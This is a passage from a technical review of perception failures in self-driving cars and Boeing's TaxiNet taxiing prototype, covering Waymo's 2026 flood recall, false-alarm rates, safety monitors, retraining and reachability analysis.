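The risk score is the largest of several terms $w_i/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance from one kind of danger and $w_i$ is that danger's weight. If the lane edge and the car ahead both have a weight of 0.4, a state half a metre from the lane edge and 10 metres from a collision scores 0.8. A state 1 metre from the edge and 2 metres from a collision scores 0.4, so the controller would receive the first state.

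Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if three conditions hold: the controller is safe when it knows the true state, the set always contains the true state, and an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The tests covered three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, 54 scenarios in all. With perfect information, all 54 were safe. With the real perception software, only the nine in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of rain and fog, the car collided or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%) and kept all nine clear-weather scenarios safe. The recovered scenarios took an average of 2.8% longer than they did with perfect information, so the car did not stay safe simply by crawling or stopping.

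In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was at some point outside the set of possible states, according to the logs. The controller then planned for a worst case milder than the real one, and the proof no longer applied. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on data not used for training.

Given that figure, the explanation seems incomplete. If a run had 100 independent steps, the set would contain the true state at every step in only about one run in 10,000. Errors tend to come in groups, so the real figure would be higher, but many of the 33 recovered runs probably had some steps where the true state was outside the set. The choice of controller also seems to have made a difference. Nine of the 12 failures happened with one controller, three with the second and none with the third. Seven of the 12 were on the road that curved left. A controller that tolerates a few bad estimates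 may matter as much as a more accurate set.

The method doesn't need a sharp boundary around the failure region, because it becomes more cautious as the uncertainty in each report grows. But the set comes from data recorded in particular weather on the same three types of road as the tests, so it could be too small in conditions the data doesn't cover.

### Waymo's limits for flooded roads

The bluntest response is to remove the region from the operational design domain. Waymo did this in 2026, after one of its cars drove into flood water. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going, so the failure was in its response rather than in detection.

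The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April it decided to issue a recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles. The driving limits were an interim measure, and the final remedy was still under development according to NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

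On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta while the interim limits were in force. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo uses other inputs besides these alerts, but they evidently didn't keep its cars off the flooded streets in time. One car had to be recovered and a few others were temporarily stuck.

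Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's journalists, was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times on a 20-minute journey that ended up taking two and a half hours. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it then chose the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through.

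The ride shows several ways a weather trigger can fail. The alert came late, and a car already on the road can't avoid water it doesn't recognise. Pulling over, the fallback, led the car into more water. The recall concerned only faster roads, so the interim limits may not have applied to these streets. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods unrelated to weather, such as those from a burst water main, which no forecast could predict.

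Waymo responded by pausing service more widely. It stopped operating in Atlanta and, according to Quartz (2026), in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms while it worked on detecting flooded roads. By 25 May, it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

In San Francisco on 18 November, the cars' caution itself caused problems. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water coming out of manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. He also couldn't reach customer support, possibly because so many other passengers were calling. Any fallback that relies on remote staff has this weakness, because bad weather affects many cars at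 once and they all need help at the same time.

Waymo had tracked this storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it paused the whole service only at about 11 a.m., after cars had become stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later, on 23 November, it stopped service from 4 a.m. because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

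A pause based on a forecast avoids late alarms and doesn't depend on the cars recognising water. But it prevents every trip while it lasts, including those on dry streets. The lost trips mattered less than usual on 23 November, because the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

These incidents don't show whether the cars themselves got better at handling floods. The car on Oak Street stopped before the water, while the one in April drove in, but the roads were different and these are only two cars. As with the school buses, the number of encounters with floods is missing.

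### Too many alarms and outdated regions

False alarms add up quickly when a monitor checks every image. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 2% gives one false alarm every five seconds. If the monitor has to flag three images in a row before the car reacts, and false alarms are independent, the car reacts needlessly about once every three and a half hours. In practice it will probably do so more often, because whatever causes a false alarm in one image, such as a reflection, is usually still there in the next. Waiting for the second and third images also adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres.

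Frequent false alarms are especially harmful when a person has to respond, because that person may start to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but can make the remaining alarms late, and lateness is one of NHTSA's concerns about Tesla's warnings.

Retraining can make a known weak region outdated. Suppose a retrained detector's error rate in low sun falls from 5% to 0.5%. With the monitor from the start of this section, an alarm in low sun is then correct 17% of the time instead of 68%, so an alarm threshold that developers lowered for the old detector will cause many needless interventions. If the retrained detector has also become worse with the sun between 10 and 14 degrees, the old trigger will not cover that range.

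The same problem affects the set of possible states used to correct perception and the behaviour oracle, which learned how the old detector behaved. Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor to keep learning from new examples, which makes it easier to update, but it still needs examples of the new detector's errors. Developers should record which version of the component each region belongs to and remeasure the region before releasing a new version. Until they have remeasured it, keeping the old trigger and adding a temporary wider one is safer than assuming that retraining has removed the weakness.

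## The whole loop on one aircraft taxiing network

TaxiNet is a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the plane's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the plane's heading and the centreline. A simple hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Boeing built TaxiNet for a US defence research programme and did not intend it for use on real flights.

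The task is small and the X-Plane flight simulator can supply the images, so researchers have tried almost every step of the loop on it. All the test results below come from simulation. The name "TaxiNet" refers to several networks trained differently for the same job, so a weakness in one may be absent from another.

### Finding the failures and their causes, 2020

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures with VerifAI, the toolkit described earlier for generating training images from errors. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley testers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't guess the gaps in advance. Their Scenic program varied six parameters:

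- the plane's starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side
- its starting point along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- its heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m.
- the type of cloud, with six options
- the amount of rain

Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many runs started further away, so the plane had 10 seconds to get within that distance and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

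The plane met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were so common that the testers didn't need an efficient search to find them. To learn what the failures had in common, they plotted the robustness score against each parameter.

The plane did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. The poor and erratic results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the images were bright and the network did very well at noon.

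Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make it much fainter. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared. This test is stronger evidence that the shadow caused the failures than a rule such as "afternoon and no cloud", which only describes when they happen.

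They also reran the failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

### Retraining on new images

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions on images from their Scenic program, using the same number of images as for the original:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
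|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread samples of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on data from all the conditions, before anyone targeted a particular weakness. This made the network's performance independent of time of day and cloud, but the network still handled the intersection badly.

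For the targeted version, the share of images from 1,200 to 1,600 metres rose from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. At the intersection, the plane then rarely left the runway but still typically strayed by several metres. Over the rest of the runway, it did worse than the two untargeted versions, which the overall score of 86% does not show.

Another experiment started from the 82% version, added 20% more images and continued training. With images of all conditions, the score rose to 85%. With images concentrated on failures found by a search, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the intersection alone, it fell to 73%. Adding targeted images can therefore lead to a lower score than adding the same number of images of all conditions. One possible reason is that images with hidden markings may not contain enough information to locate the centreline, however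 many the network trains on.

Fremont and colleagues went through the loop only once, and they say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### A monitor learned from simulated runs, 2021

Retraining had left many failures, so the VerifAI researchers added a monitor that decides when to stop using TaxiNet. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, built it as follows:

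1. Simulate 500 runs and record the conditions at every time step.
2. Keep only information that the plane could measure reliably in operation. They left out the camera image and the network's estimates, because those are what the monitor has to check.
3. Label each moment by what happens next. The method skips five time steps, to allow time to react, and looks at the following ten. The moment counts as safe if the plane meets the requirement in at least eight of them. The limit here was 2.5 metres instead of 1.5.
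4. Train a decision tree on these examples, weighted to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers.

When the tree predicts a violation, a safe controller takes over from TaxiNet.

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the plane's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. These alarms matched the conditions in which the shadow causes trouble, even though the monitor had no information about shadows.

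The plane still left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along. Long black skid marks covered the centreline there, and none of the monitor's inputs described them. The 2020 study had included a tyre mark as a parameter but dropped it because its effect was negligible. A long stretch of marks may cause failures that a single mark does not, or the two networks may have differed.

A second monitor also received information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. After ten steps on a marked stretch, it switched to the safe controller, which steered the plane back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control once the plane had passed the marks.

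Torfah and colleagues show this with example runs, in which the monitor clearly helped. They don't report how often the plane failed with and without the monitor, how many alarms were false, or how much of the time the safe controller was in control, so we don't know how much safety the system gained or how much performance it lost. The safe controller was a simple program standing in for a human, so the tests don't show how well a pilot would respond to a sudden alarm.

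It is also unclear how a real plane would get information about skid marks without its camera. In slides for the accompanying tutorial, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) list the plane's current position as the extra input instead. A monitor that used position would learn where the marks are on this runway and would need new data for any other runway.

A larger tree could use more inputs but would be harder for engineers to check. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) addresses this tradeoff by generating several readable diagrams of a taxiing monitor, each with a different balance between accuracy and simplicity.

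### Mapping every starting state that fails

Reachability analysis finds all the starting states from which the plane will leave the runway. The state consists of the plane's distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading. The plane moves at a constant 5 m/s, and the controller sets the rate of turn to

$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta})$$

where $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{\theta}$ are the network's estimates of the cross-track and heading errors. Each starting state $x$ has a value

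$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} \ell\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

where $x(\tau)$ is the plane's state after time $\tau$, and $\ell$ is its distance from the edge of the runway, negative once it has left. This is the robustness score for "always stay on the runway", calculated for every starting state. The states with a value of zero or less are the ones that fail.

A state's value is the lower of its own distance from the edge and the value of the state the plane reaches a moment later. If the plane is 4 metres from the edge and its steering takes it to a state with a value of −1, the value of its current state is also −1. So instead of simulating a whole run from each state, the method needs only one simulated image per state, to determine how the plane would steer there.

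*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) first did this with 101 values for each of the three numbers, or about a million states, in 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every state would take 67.5 days, but a developer who only wants to find failures wouldn't do that. Random testing needed an average of 145 runs to find a case of one hard-to-find failure, in which the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. At six seconds per run, random testing would find about 27 such cases in 6.5 hours. The advantage of reachability is that it produces a complete map, where an engineer can find such a failure by investigating an odd bulge in the failing area.

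Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed the cause by covering the marking with a runway-coloured patch, after which the plane stayed on course. It also stayed on course at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. From other starting states, the plane did worse at night because the centreline was also too dark. They also computed a map for a plane with perfect perception, which separates failures caused by the network from those that no estimate could prevent, such as when the plane starts at the edge facing outwards.

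### A failure detector and a fallback, 2024

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the analysis to three times of day, two cloud conditions and five runways. It replaced the grid of states with a neural network that learns $V$ from samples. Computing $V$ for one runway took about 15 hours this way, compared with 19 on a grid. The resulting map is a learned approximation, so it may be wrong in places.

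Cloud and the plane's shadow made little difference in this study, unlike in the 2020 study. The researchers used a different TaxiNet network, which averages and shrinks each image before processing it. They think this removes most of the effect of cloud, and it may do the same for shadows.

The map also supplies labels for a failure detector. An image counts as a failure if the plane would leave the runway after starting from the state in which the camera took the image. Chakraborty and colleagues trained an image classifier on 240,000 images labeled this way, taken on three runways in the morning and at night. They tested it on evening images from those runways and two new ones.

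To choose the alarm threshold, they took failure images that they had not used in training and found the score that 99.5% of them reached. This is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees a catch rate for new images of the same kind. The resulting threshold was very low, a 1.9% predicted probability of failure:

| Alarm threshold | Failure images caught | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
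| 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| 1.9% | 99.2% | 89.8% |

These are averages over all five runways. The guarantee doesn't cover a new time of day or a new runway, and the catch rate fell below 99.5% in five of the ten combinations of runway and cloud. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, the detector caught 99.9% of failure images but misclassified 28 to 30% of all images, and almost all of these errors were false alarms.

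Labelling images by the size of the network's error worked less well, because the controller recovered from some large errors while some small ones took the plane off the runway. Disagreement among five versions of the network was also a poor signal, since in some failing states all five agreed on a wrong answer. The detector itself made mistakes near the edge of the failing area, where almost identical images can lead to different outcomes, and on a runway with yellow lines, which its training images lacked.

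In the main fallback, the plane slows by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. In one test case, this cut the share of starting states that lead to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%. An earlier version of the detector, from *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), had reduced it to 18.24%.

Some of this gain may come from the time limit. A plane moving at 5 m/s needs 500 flagged images to stop, which takes 20 seconds at the 25 images per second the system can process. The 2024 maps cover only ten seconds, so a slower plane might count as safe because it hasn't reached the edge yet. Slowing down does help in itself, because the plane turns more tightly at the same rate of turn. The study doesn't report how often the plane slowed unnecessarily.

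### Retraining on the mapped failures

Separately, Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the network on its original training data plus images from failing states. These images came from one runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington state, in clear conditions in the morning and at night. The simulator supplied the correct position and heading for each image. The team included extra copies of the images so that the failures had enough weight in training.

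After retraining, the failing area shrank by 20%. On a second runway, in Atlanta, the network's average error over 125 random runs fell by 10%. But some starting states on the Atlanta runway that had been safe with the old network failed with the new one. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but don't say how many states became worse. The retrained system also failed where another runway joined from the right, a feature missing from the added images.

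The fallback achieves its gain by slowing the plane, so the 42% and 20% reductions don't show that it is better than retraining. Nobody tested the two methods together.

### What each method assumed about the simulator

| | VerifAI analysis, 2020 | VerifAI monitor, 2021 | Reachability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Failure rates and their causes | A rule for switching controllers | A map of failing starting states |
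| Runways | One | One | Five |
| How the plane moves | X-Plane's flight model | X-Plane's flight model | A three-number model at constant speed |
| What it needs from the simulator | Complete runs | Complete runs, with conditions the plane can measure | An image for any chosen state |

All three assume that X-Plane's light, shadows and runway paint are close enough to real ones. The shadow experiment, for example, shows that simulated shadows confuse the network, but checking whether real shadows do too would require real images. Reachability also assumes that the image depends only on the plane's state and the listed conditions. A gust of wind or a vehicle crossing the runway would break that assumption, though complete simulations could include both.

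### TaxiNet work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the taxiing task, often to try to prove that a system is safe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a version whose network sorts the plane's position and heading into classes instead of estimating exact values.

Camera images are too large for most proof methods, so some researchers replace the camera with a small network that generates an image from the plane's state. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that joins such a generator to the taxiing controller. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the plane's state and two for variation in the image.

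A proof that relies on an image generator applies only to images the generator can produce. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. It reproduced unseen simulator images of the taxiing task more accurately than the older generator. But they tested their proof method only on emergency braking, so their work doesn't show that TaxiNet is safe.

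### What carries over to road driving

Taxiing is an easy case because the plane moves slowly, follows a painted line and has the runway to itself. Even so, 14% of runs still failed after retraining, training on targeted images sometimes made the network worse, and the first monitor missed the skid marks. Developers of self-driving cars should expect the same problems and test for them. The methods for finding causes, such as switching off shadows or covering a marking, also work in a driving simulator.

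The specific weaknesses and percentages don't carry over to other systems, and they already differ between versions of TaxiNet. The fallback is also simpler for a taxiing aircraft than for a car, because stopping on a road can cause a collision or block traffic. Every taxiing image has one correct answer, the plane's position and heading, while a driving policy may have several acceptable actions or none.

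The complete maps are the hardest part to transfer. Adding one other vehicle, with its own position, heading and speed, would increase the state from three numbers to seven. With 101 values for each number, the simulator would have to render about 10¹⁴ images, which would take around 77,000 years at the speed of the 2022 study. In that study, Chakraborty and Bansal also took about 6.5 days to map a wheeled indoor robot with five numbers in its state, even with a coarser grid. Learning the map from samples avoids the grid, but the 2024 test of this method had only three state numbers and two environmental conditions.
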